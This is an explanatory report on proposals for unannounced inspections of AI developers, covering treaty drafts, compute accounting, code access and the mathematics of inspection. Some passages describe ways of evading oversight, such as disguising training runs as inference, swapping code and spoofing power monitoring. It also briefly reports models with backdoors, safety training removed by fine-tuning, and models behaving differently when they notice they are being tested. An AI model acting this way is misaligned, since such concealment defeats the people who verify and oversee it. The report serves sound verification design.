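# Unannounced Inspections of AI Developers and Access to Their Source Code

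## What are unscheduled inspections of AI developers, and who proposes them?

An unscheduled inspection of an AI developer is a visit or data request made with no notice, or only hours' notice, of its time, place or target. Most proposals come from people who want governments to limit the development of advanced AI and who doubt that companies or rival states would respect a limit that nobody checks. No treaty gives an international body this power over AI companies, though some national regulators can already demand documents or enter premises. The detailed international schemes, none of which has been adopted, are a draft treaty, an essay in an online magazine, and an academic plan for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

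Suppose an engineer at a company that trains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tells an international agency that the company has been running a far larger training job than it declared. She says it has split the work across several projects so that no single record looks unusual. On Tuesday morning the agency tells the host government that it wants access to the company's main data centre within 24 hours. Officials watch the site overnight and search the cars that leave. On Wednesday six inspectors arrive. They ask for records of every job that ran on the centre's chips over the past three months, the programs those jobs used, the data that went in and the model that came out. They examine all this on the company's own machines while an employee watches, and they take no copies.

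The engineer and the six inspectors are fictional, but the 24 hours, the searches at the gate, the supervised reading and the ban on removing data come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans.

### What the inspectors would ask to see

Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that prepare data, train a model and run it. A competent engineer can read it and remember the important parts, so a ban on copying does not address every concern about giving inspectors access. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They determine most of what the model does, and whoever copies them has the model. Reading weights line by line reveals little, so an inspector who asks for them usually wants to run the model or confirm that a file matches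 the one the company declared earlier.

Training data is the text, images, recorded interactions and practice tasks a model learns from. Compute logs record which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and at whose request. In the imagined visit the logs matter most, because the engineer's allegation is about the size of a job, and an inspector can work out that size from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

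Developers regard much of this material as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's method for filtering training data and the code that coordinates thousands of chips can both qualify.

A third-party inspector is not part of the developer or any of its business partners. A cloud company that rents chips to the developer is therefore not a third party, even though it may have excellent logs. Private auditors, government officials and the staff of an international body can all be third parties, but they raise very different concerns.

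Inspections also differ in what triggers them. A routine inspection follows an agreed timetable and checks what the developer has declared. In a random inspection, a lottery determines the date, site or machine, so being selected does not imply suspicion. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a particular site where someone suspects a violation, so requesting one amounts to an accusation. In practice, an inspection can combine these types. For example, a developer may know months ahead that inspectors will come on 4 March but not which of its 2,000 racks of chips they will open.

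### Notice, inspector and depth

People debating "unannounced inspections" tend to conflate three choices that a government could make separately: how much notice to give, whom to send, and how much to let the inspectors see.

Inspectors can give anywhere from several weeks' notice to none. They can also announce when an inspection will happen without revealing its target, as in the example of the racks.

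Who has reason to object to an inspection depends on who conducts it. A private auditor paid by the developer may be too lenient. The developer's own government can compel answers and already holds state secrets, but foreign governments have little reason to believe its findings. Inspectors from a rival government would satisfy that government, but the host government will suspect them of spying because they work for a rival. An international body falls somewhere between the two, since it has to recruit its staff from member states, including rivals.

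In the least intrusive inspections, inspectors count chips and measure a building's electricity use. With more access they read logs, then code and data, and with the most access they hold a copy of the model's weights.

A random check for tampering with a rack of chips can come with no notice and reveal almost nothing about the model. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a long period with access close to an employee's, gives full notice and sees a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such evaluators. The common objection that surprise inspections would expose source code is therefore mostly about how much inspectors can see and who they are, since an inspector who made an appointment could remember the same code. Notice does help a company protect secrets, because a week's warning gives it more time than an hour's to check visitors'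 identities and put unrelated projects out of sight.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has proposed the most detailed scheme, a treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, built with anything like current techniques, would lead to human extinction. The treaty has two versions, which differ on points that matter for inspections. One is on the book's website, and the other is a paper from MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

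Both versions base their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps). Under the current draft, as described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP and ban any run above 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10²³. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the computation used to train good models of mid-2025, so the treaty would stop the leading developers from training new models at their usual scale.

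Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and assume that owners get half of the chip's peak speed in practice. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft therefore exempts owners of sixteen chips or fewer, and requires governments to place every larger cluster in a facility that they declare and open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

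The draft treaty gives the deepest access to source code through a review that the developer knows about in advance. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may begin, the government concerned must report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. Staff of the treaty's technical body read this material under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure channel, and a log records what they open. Inspectors from the United States and China, both at the site, must each approve the run in writing after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices out of the building. During the run, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages.

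Limits on computation would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The treaty therefore also bans certain research, which is much harder to check than a chip count because a few people with ordinary computers could break the ban.

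Article IX addresses that problem. Each state would set up or empower a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them which research is banned and punishes violations. International checks would add interviews with people who used to work on banned topics, monitoring of where they now work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. These organisations include former AI research companies, so today's leading developers would host resident auditors even after they stopped doing AI research.

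The versions differ on who supplies the auditors. Under Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, they would come from a new International Superintelligence Agency, which would also monitor researchers' whereabouts. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would provide the auditors and conduct the interviews, which the researcher's home state could attend. This version drops the monitoring of whereabouts.

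They think there are few enough people for interviews to be feasible. They add up the contributors that six companies list for their main models, which gives 2,708 people, and round the total for all top companies up to about 5,000. Contributor lists are a crude guide, since some companies publish none and a list may include people who did little, but the figure would have to be far too low for interviews to be impractical. It is less clear whether an interview would reveal anything that the researcher's own government wanted hidden.

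Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would allow unscheduled inspections when there is credible information about dangerous AI activity. That information may come from a state's satellites and intelligence services, or from whistleblowers. The treaty would void whistleblowers' non-disclosure agreements and offer them asylum. A state may request an inspection, or the agency's own analysis may prompt one. The Executive Council decides by majority, and the host state must open the site within 24 hours of the call for inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team, which is drawn from lists the agency prepares beforehand. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the number.

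Scher and colleagues keep nearly all of this but change the vote. Their Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs the consent of both. MIRI's 2026 summary keeps the unanimity rule. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, and most frontier development takes place in these two countries. The website version avoids this problem because a conference of all the member states elects the Council under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty.

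Scher and colleagues describe challenge inspections as critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other will cheat. The threat is not very credible if the suspect can veto the inspection. To verify compliance by the United States and China, their proposal relies mainly on permanent measures, including resident inspectors at declared data centres and separate American and Chinese verification efforts that draw on each country's intelligence services. Challenge inspections would mainly apply to other countries.

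The paper's Article XI could also remove the surprise from an inspection. It lets a worried state raise its concern with the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation fails, the worried state may request a challenge inspection. A government that took this route would give its suspect most of a week's warning, but Article X does not require any government to take it.

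Both versions have a secrecy clause worded much like the IAEA's. The division that collects information must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on to the Council only what bears on the treaty. The versions differ in how much this would protect a developer. *Article IV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty forbids the agency to share information about a declared training run unless it finds a violation. Scher and colleagues require their technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. An American company's protection against its Chinese competitors would then depend on the inspectors' judgment about what was pertinent, because whatever they wrote down would go to Beijing.

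The proposers list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks, along with the loss of the American lead in AI. They would let the most sensitive sites, such as military data centres, replace some physical access with automated monitoring. In the conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

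### Whole-Lab Inspection

A newer proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would examine the companies more deeply and require fewer institutions. In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. A week later, AI Frontiers published *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay on the proposal. The essay credits the premise to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

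American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to code repositories, work logs, company messages and live data on what the chips are doing. The essay compares this to the access of a chief information security officer, who can see across all of a company's systems, but without the power to operate them. Inspectors could question employees at their desks and use AI agents to read through the records and flag anything that deserved a human's attention.

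The scheme depends on companies already monitoring themselves closely. According to AI Frontiers, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to make training data, and log every experiment and every job that staff submit to the chips. Companies could then give an inspector access to all this largely by providing a login. Inspectors would see less if AI Frontiers overstates how much companies record screens and keystrokes, or if staff move sensitive conversations off company systems once foreigners can read them.

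Such access would let the two governments enforce more detailed rules than a cap on computation. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most chips are AI systems doing research on better AI systems, the most dangerous activity according to the essay. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop agents from starting training runs. They could also check the data used in post-training, the later stage that gives a model particular skills, and allow training for medicine while forbidding training for general computer use.

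Whole-Lab Inspection does not require surprise visits, because the inspectors are there permanently. But a company that has opened its whole repository still cannot predict which file an inspector will open next, and it cannot tidy up everything. Under the usual definition, the hidden element of an unscheduled inspection can be its target, so Whole-Lab Inspection amounts to an unscheduled inspection that continues indefinitely.

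Resident inspectors cannot inspect a laboratory they don't know about, so the essay proposes counting chips. A few firms make nearly all of them, so governments could obtain production and sales records, subtract the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. The essay concedes that companies would become transparent to a competing nation, but argues that states can already steal most of the secrets this would expose.

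American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is a fair precedent for rivals admitting each other to sensitive places, but a weaker one for the depth of access. Inspectors don't learn how to build a warhead by counting warheads, but they might learn a great deal from six months with a competitor's training code.

### A phased "IAEA for AI"

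Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, is much more cautious about putting inspectors on site. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The plan has five phases. First, government AI safety institutes would test the newest models. Second, they would set up ways to share data and conduct joint tests. Third, diplomats would turn the results into common standards at international summits. Fourth, the agency would start to monitor compliance, initially by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Fifth, it would move on to trial audits and inspections of data centres.

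Belfield's reasons for that order are historical. The IAEA dates from 1957, and its model inspection agreement from the early 1970s. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other means that didn't require permission. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield concludes that inspections should cover only the largest clusters and be designed from the start to protect trade secrets.

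Belfield's inspections would also come after the monitoring phase because inspectors would be checking the remote monitoring system, which has to exist first. During the monitoring phase, the agency would try out remote, cryptographic checks. One design he describes sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips; a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is occupied, not what it is working on. Inspectors would then only need to open randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring.

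Sampling of this kind can be effective with few checks. If a share *p* of the racks has been altered and inspectors open *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered rack is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 2 per cent altered and 100 opened, that is about 87 per cent. This assumes that inspectors recognise any tampering they see and that the list they sample from includes every rack. Belfield similarly argues that a frontier training run would need so many smuggled chips that random audits would probably find some evidence of diversion.

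His agency would probably not include China. He cites general antagonism, Chinese resentment of American chip export controls and fear of Chinese espionage as the obstacles. He instead expects a club of American allies that would sell advanced chips only to states that met its standards. Inspections would be far easier to accept in such a club, but it would exclude the country whose activities worry its members most. He acknowledges that his main assumption is that progress will keep depending on enormous training runs. If small runs became enough, his plan would be much less effective, and inspections of the largest clusters would target the wrong sites.

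### What supporters and opponents claim

American and Chinese experts writing jointly have so far proposed much less than Whole-Lab Inspection. A September 2026 Straits Times article, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes recommendations by scholars at the Brookings Institution and Fudan University for red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over major cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents. Neither government had endorsed them. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out three complementary approaches to checking commitments, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Shih, Song and colleagues consider some of the mechanisms more mature than others and want more research and testing before anyone settles on an arrangement.

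Supporters of inspections claim that people with access to logs and code could verify limits on AI now, without new technology, and that no state will hold back unless it can see its rival doing the same. Opponents reply that governments will refuse any check that exposes trade secrets or other sensitive information, that a state determined to cheat could disguise what its chips are doing, and that tools for verifying limits without exposing such information need years of further work. AI Frontiers reports these objections while arguing against them. Governments also have broader objections. According to The Straits Times, Donald Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

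## What could inspectors learn from source code, and what else would they need?

An inspector can work out how often a slot machine pays out by reading its source code, because a programmer wrote the odds into it. Similarly, an auditor can find the line in a bank's traditional loan program that turns down applicants whose income is too low. A large language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Its training code shows how the developer made it, but not whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent.

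In 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chooses which posts people see. As the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the code did not spell out how to rank posts, because models had learned that from users' past behaviour. Twitter could not release the models or the data without violating users' privacy. The code also lacked the formula that sets how much a like counts relative to a reply, which Twitter changed often and stored elsewhere. Narayanan found one explicit rule, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He could not say how many more people saw those posts as a result, since that also depends on how users react.

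X, formerly Twitter, released newer code in January 2026, but outsiders learned even less from it. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the company withheld the weightings it had disclosed in 2023, and a language model now does much of the ranking. Researchers received the code to run the system but not the model itself.

An inspector with legal powers could demand the missing pieces. Which ones matter depends on the rule.

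### What each kind of record can show

The data pipeline consists of the programs that collect, filter and mix training data, along with the data itself. Inspectors would need access to it to check compliance with rules about what a model may learn from, such as a ban on certain biological data or on pirated books. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who examined widely used datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) stresses that developers can train very different models on the same data. An inspector who finds virology papers in the data therefore still doesn't know how much virology the model learned.

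Training code comes with a configuration, often a separate file, that sets the size of the model, the number of chips and the length of the run. Together, the code and configuration could help inspectors check a rule about methods, such as MIRI's requirement that a training run use only techniques on an approved list. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. But the resulting model also depends on the data and on the random numbers from which training starts.

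In the later stages of training, a model attempts practice tasks and a program scores the attempts. The model learns to do more of whatever scores well, so this reward and grading code is the closest thing to a written statement of what the developer wants. Inspectors would naturally look there to check a rule that allowed training for medicine but not for general computer use. A Facebook case that Cen and Alur recount shows both the value and the limits of reading such code. Around 2017, one of the objective functions in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit might have pushed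 Facebook to justify the choice. That seems right, although an auditor reading the code in 2017 would have seen only the weight, not its effect on people's feeds. With language models, the grader may itself be a model. The grading code may then do little more than request a score from that model, so the inspector needs the grader's weights too.

Inspectors need a model's weights to check compliance with rules about what the model can do. With the weights, they can run the model, examine its internal calculations, and fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples). Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. An inspector who repeats this learns what someone who stole the model could make it do. However, the weights don't show why the developer built the model that way, and under much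 of American law, blame depends partly on intent. They also don't reliably show how much computation went into them.

Many proposed rules would require developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, and the developer's own evaluation results are the obvious evidence that it did. These results can mislead even when they are accurate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that some developers report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Summaries are also hard to check. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could have judged this for itself if it had seen the full reports and transcripts. Even full reports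 leave out tests that the developer chose not to run.

Compute logs can help inspectors check compliance with rules on the size of training runs. They don't show what a model can do, and their reliability depends on how honestly the company labels its jobs.

Internal messages could help inspectors establish what a company knew and when, which would matter if, for instance, a rule required it to report dangerous findings within a few days. Messages and design documents may also show why engineers preferred one approach to another. They won't include what people said only in person, and an engineer who writes that a model is harmless may be wrong.

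### Checking for an undeclared training run

Suppose a rule requires developers to declare every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Inspectors arrive at a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and want to know whether an undeclared run took place there in the past 90 days.

Inspectors would first calculate that the 10,000 chips had 21.6 million chip-hours available over the 90 days (10,000 × 24 × 90). If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 per cent of the total. The inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a violation.

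Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, call this approach compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. In the example, inspectors would compare:

- the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with the list of chips that the company declared, since an undeclared chip has undeclared hours;
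- the log of jobs with the chip-hours available;
- the electricity records with the log, because a chip that the log shows as idle should draw little power;
- the configuration of each large job with its label, to see whether a job labelled as serving customers was in fact changing a model's weights;
- the saved weights that each job loaded and produced, because a job that picks up where another stopped belongs to the same training run.

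The last comparison would catch the company described in the engineer's tip-off, because the chain of saved weights would connect its modest-looking projects.

Source code alone would not show inspectors what training runs a company had carried out. The same program can train a small model on ten chips in an hour or a very large one on 10,000 chips in a month, and inspectors would need the configuration and the logs to tell which it had done. A program in a repository may have run once, 50 times or never. A company that hides a training run can also hide the code for it.

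Code does help inspectors check labels, which are the weak point of the accounting. A developer hiding training would usually disguise it as inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Inspectors could try to tell the two apart from outside by measuring the chips' power use or the traffic between them, but Scher and Thiergart consider many such measurements easy to spoof. A state could, for example, accept 20 per cent slower training to make it look like inference. They suggest that inspectors read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, to learn what power use to expect from genuine inference on that model, and afterwards monitor only the power.

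Another of their ideas does not involve code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and slow the connections between groups. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions do not, so this would prevent large-scale training but allow inference to continue. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment. The slower connections would also hamper permitted work, especially with images and video, and a new way of training that needs less communication might get past the limit.

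Inspecting only one building could also miss a training run spread over several. Ten data centres of this size that each left 1 per cent of their time unexplained would together have enough unexplained computing time for seven runs at the threshold. Companies are learning to split a single run between sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

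### Is the code on the screen the code that ran?

Inspectors who read a training program and find nothing wrong have checked only the file that an employee opened for them. A large repository contains thousands of versions of such files, and the company may have used a different one.

Job logs normally record which version of the code each job used. But the company's own software writes those logs, and the code may also load settings from elsewhere, as Twitter's did. Inspectors can make it harder for a developer to substitute different code by taking logs directly from the machines and questioning engineers separately about the same job. If the developer files cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the code and data, before training, they would expose a later swap. Replaying part of the training would test whether that code produces the model's weights.

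Even if inspectors can connect the code to the weights, they still need to know that customers are using those weights. Innocent mismatches are common. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably in the weeks before its release, so that outside evaluators test a version the company never sells. To detect deliberate swaps, Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Both sides could then confirm that the tested model is the one in use. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

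The code inspectors see is much better evidence in a domestic inspection than in an international one. A private company that shows a regulator the wrong code also has to falsify its logs and power records and get its engineers to lie, any of whom may report it. A government that runs its own secret project can order people to keep quiet and can build the false record from the beginning.

### Access levels for outside evaluators

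Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but usually with far less access than inspectors would want. Most third-party assessments rely on publicly available information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). When developers do share non-public information, they have considerable influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers, and what the assessors may publish.

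Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and the model's written reasoning; use a version without trained refusals; switch safety filters off | Which data sources it excluded, the standing instructions it gives the model, how its safeguards work, brief assertions about its own tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
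| AL2 | Also fine-tune on their own data and see the probability of each possible next word | Also the settings of the released product and detailed methods of its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also read and change the model's internal calculations and test the safety filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, how it selected the data, and full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, when the decision to release depends on the results |

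Evaluators would have at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a model whose developer keeps its weights private. They still think companies could offer AL2 now without much risk.

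None of the three levels includes the training code or the compute logs, which makes sense because their purpose is to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. But even an evaluator with the highest level of access could not check the rule in the worked example, or know whether the developer was training a second, undeclared model in another building.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale, called AI Assurance Levels, that spells out what a reader has to assume in order to trust an audit's conclusions. The scale would help with the problem of matching the code inspectors are shown to the code that ran. An inspector who accepts the company's word that the two match has made a large assumption, and readers of the findings ought to know it.

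### Is testing through an interface enough?

People who work on evaluation disagree about how much evaluators can learn from black-box testing, which means only asking a model questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that this amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe, and compare it to biology without a microscope.

The main difficulty with testing a model by questioning it is that there are far too many possible questions. A tester can find an input that makes the model misbehave, but no number of good answers proves that such an input doesn't exist. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, may never show up in testing. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users by adapting to their politics. A tester could collect many conversations and find no sign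 of flattery, but it would be much stronger evidence of its absence if nothing in the model's internals distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. They admit that the tools for reading internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

Cen and Alur make the best case for black-box tests. Because the tester uses the actual product, nobody can dismiss a bad result as a feature of some other model that the same code might have produced. The tests reveal few trade secrets, work on any design, and are cheap enough to repeat. Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

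Inspectors who see only a model's answers can be misled. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can examine a model's internals have a better chance of noticing this than those who see only its answers.

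The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum, and agree that testers cannot use it to judge a developer's intentions or practices. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box access is useful. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, sensibly argues in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Evaluators may need only inputs and outputs to test for unlawful discrimination, but to assess what criminals could do with a stolen model, they may need everything the criminals would have.

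### Which rules need code access?

When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs against outputs. The claim is mostly right about performance, though Casper and colleagues call it unsubstantiated. If a rule says that a model must not help people build biological weapons or must not reject job applicants because of their race, the inspector should test the model. Access to the weights and the ability to fine-tune them will improve the test. The code may save evaluators weeks of work by letting them reuse the developer's fine-tuning setup, but they will still judge compliance by what the model does.

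Inspectors can check compliance with limits on computation mostly from chip counts, logs and electricity records. They need the source code mainly when they doubt a company's description of a computing job.

Other rules concern how developers work, such as a ban on a training technique, a requirement to filter certain data, or a prohibition on AI agents that start training runs by themselves. Inspectors cannot reliably check compliance with these rules from a model's answers, because developers can reach similar behaviour by different routes. They have to see the code, the configuration and the data, and they need some evidence that the developer used them. Google's argument does not apply to such rules, since it is about the quality of the product.

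Bans on research are the hardest for inspectors to verify, because breaking them takes so few people and chips. Inspectors would find nothing unusual in the logs of large data centres, and there might be no finished model to test. Code small enough to fit on a memory stick would be almost the only physical evidence of the violation.

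## Does surprise make inspections work better?

How much surprise helps inspectors depends on what they are looking for, how much the company would gain by hiding it, and how much the company would lose if caught. With an hour's warning, an engineer could carry a memory stick of forbidden code out of the building, but nobody could remove 10,000 chips from a data centre.

### When does cheating pay?

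Economists and arms control theorists study this with a simple model, the inspection game. A firm gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Inspectors visit with probability *p*, and a visit finds the violation with probability *d*. The inspectors therefore catch the firm with probability *pd*, and on average a violation earns it

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *L*.

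Obeying the rule earns nothing extra, so a violation does not pay when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

Suppose that *g* is 1 and *L* is 4. If inspectors who arrive without warning find 80 per cent of violations, they need to visit with a probability of 0.25 to deter the firm. If a warning gives the firm time to hide things and inspectors find only 30 per cent, they need to visit with a probability of about 0.67, so a regulator that gives notice would need nearly three times as many visits.

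A heavier penalty can make up for the warning, as these figures for *g* = 1 show:

| Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of a visit needed without warning (*d* = 0.8) | Chance of a visit needed with warning (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | impossible |
| 4 | 25% | 67% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 33% |

If the firm would lose no more from being caught than it would gain from the violation, announced visits cannot deter it even if they are certain to happen, because it would still get away with the violation 70 per cent of the time.

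Inspectors also choose whether to visit, which makes this a game. Visits cost money, so inspectors wouldn't make them if they knew that every firm obeyed, but firms would cheat if they knew that no one would visit. Suppose that catching a violation is worth ten times what a visit costs. Surprise visits are then worth making if at least 12.5 per cent of firms are cheating, and announced visits if at least 33 per cent are. A regulator that weighs costs would therefore tolerate far more cheating before sending inspectors if it had to announce its visits.

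The model leaves out a lot. Real managers don't know *p* or *d*, and many obey rules because they think they should. Deterrence also depends on a cheating firm's chance of being visited, which tip-offs can raise well above the average. If inspectors used a lottery to allocate the draft treaty's maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year among a country's 80 data centres, each would have a 25 per cent chance of a visit, but a whistleblower could direct inspectors to the one where the cheating was happening.

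For AI, *g* is the hardest number to estimate. A company or government may believe that a secret training run would give it a lasting lead, in which case *g* could be far larger than any fine. With *g* at 100 and *L* still at 4, inspectors would have to catch 96 per cent of violations.

### Checking jobs at random

Inspectors who have got into the building still can't read everything. Suppose that a company ran 200 training jobs last quarter and five of them broke a rule. If inspectors open 20 jobs at random, the probability that they miss all five is

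(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59,

so they find at least one with a probability of about 41 per cent. If they open 60, it is about 84 per cent. The simpler formula for racks of chips would give 40 and 78 per cent, because it ignores the fact that every clean job they open leaves fewer places for the bad ones to be.

Random checks catch repeated violations more reliably than a single one. If only one job out of 200 broke the rule, 20 checks would find it 10 per cent of the time. Inspectors looking for one very large training run should therefore start with the jobs that used the most chip time. A company might respond by splitting the run into 30 small jobs, but a random 20 out of the 200 would then include at least one of the pieces about 97 per cent of the time. The inspectors might still not recognise it, because a piece of a large run may look like an ordinary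 small job.

As with the racks of chips, these calculations assume that inspectors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the 41 per cent falls to about 23. The calculations also assume that the company learns which jobs the inspectors have selected only when it is too late to alter them. Most importantly, they assume that the list of jobs is complete, because inspectors can't select a job that isn't on it, however many they check.

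Regulators work from incomplete lists of the sites they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for Americans. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a substantial number of foreign factories were missing from its catalogue. A Chinese plant might sell an ingredient to a German company that ships the finished medicine to the United States, and not realise that it has to register. The catalogue also included factories that did not belong there, and about 40 per cent of the inspections FDA assigned to its China office in the 2017 and 2018 fiscal years were of sites it had no need to inspect. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty with a company that rents chips from someone else and leaves the jobs it runs on them out of its own log.

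For routine inspections, the FDA gives priority to factories it has never inspected or has not inspected for five years, then ranks the others by risk. This sends inspectors where they are likely to do the most good, but a factory that knows it ranks low can expect no routine inspection for some years. A regulator could also choose a few sites by lottery from the full list.

### Does notice change what inspectors find?

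In the United States, FDA almost always inspected without notice, but it announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead. GAO pointed out that this notice may have let manufacturers fix problems before inspectors saw them. Yet inspectors found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, according to FDA figures reported by the National Law Review. Weeks of warning evidently don't eliminate every problem, but we can't tell from these figures how many they did eliminate, because the foreign factories may have been worse to begin with.

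A fair test has to compare similar factories given different amounts of notice. FDA first tried short notice in India between January 2014 and August 2015, giving factories one business day's warning or less. In Newsweek (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban called the scheme successful and its end inexplicable. But FDA told GAO that it ended the scheme because it covered a single country and lacked a proper protocol and evaluation criteria, and because the agency needed to analyse the data it had collected. Even if inspectors found more problems in those months, FDA had no agreed way to work out how much the short notice contributed.

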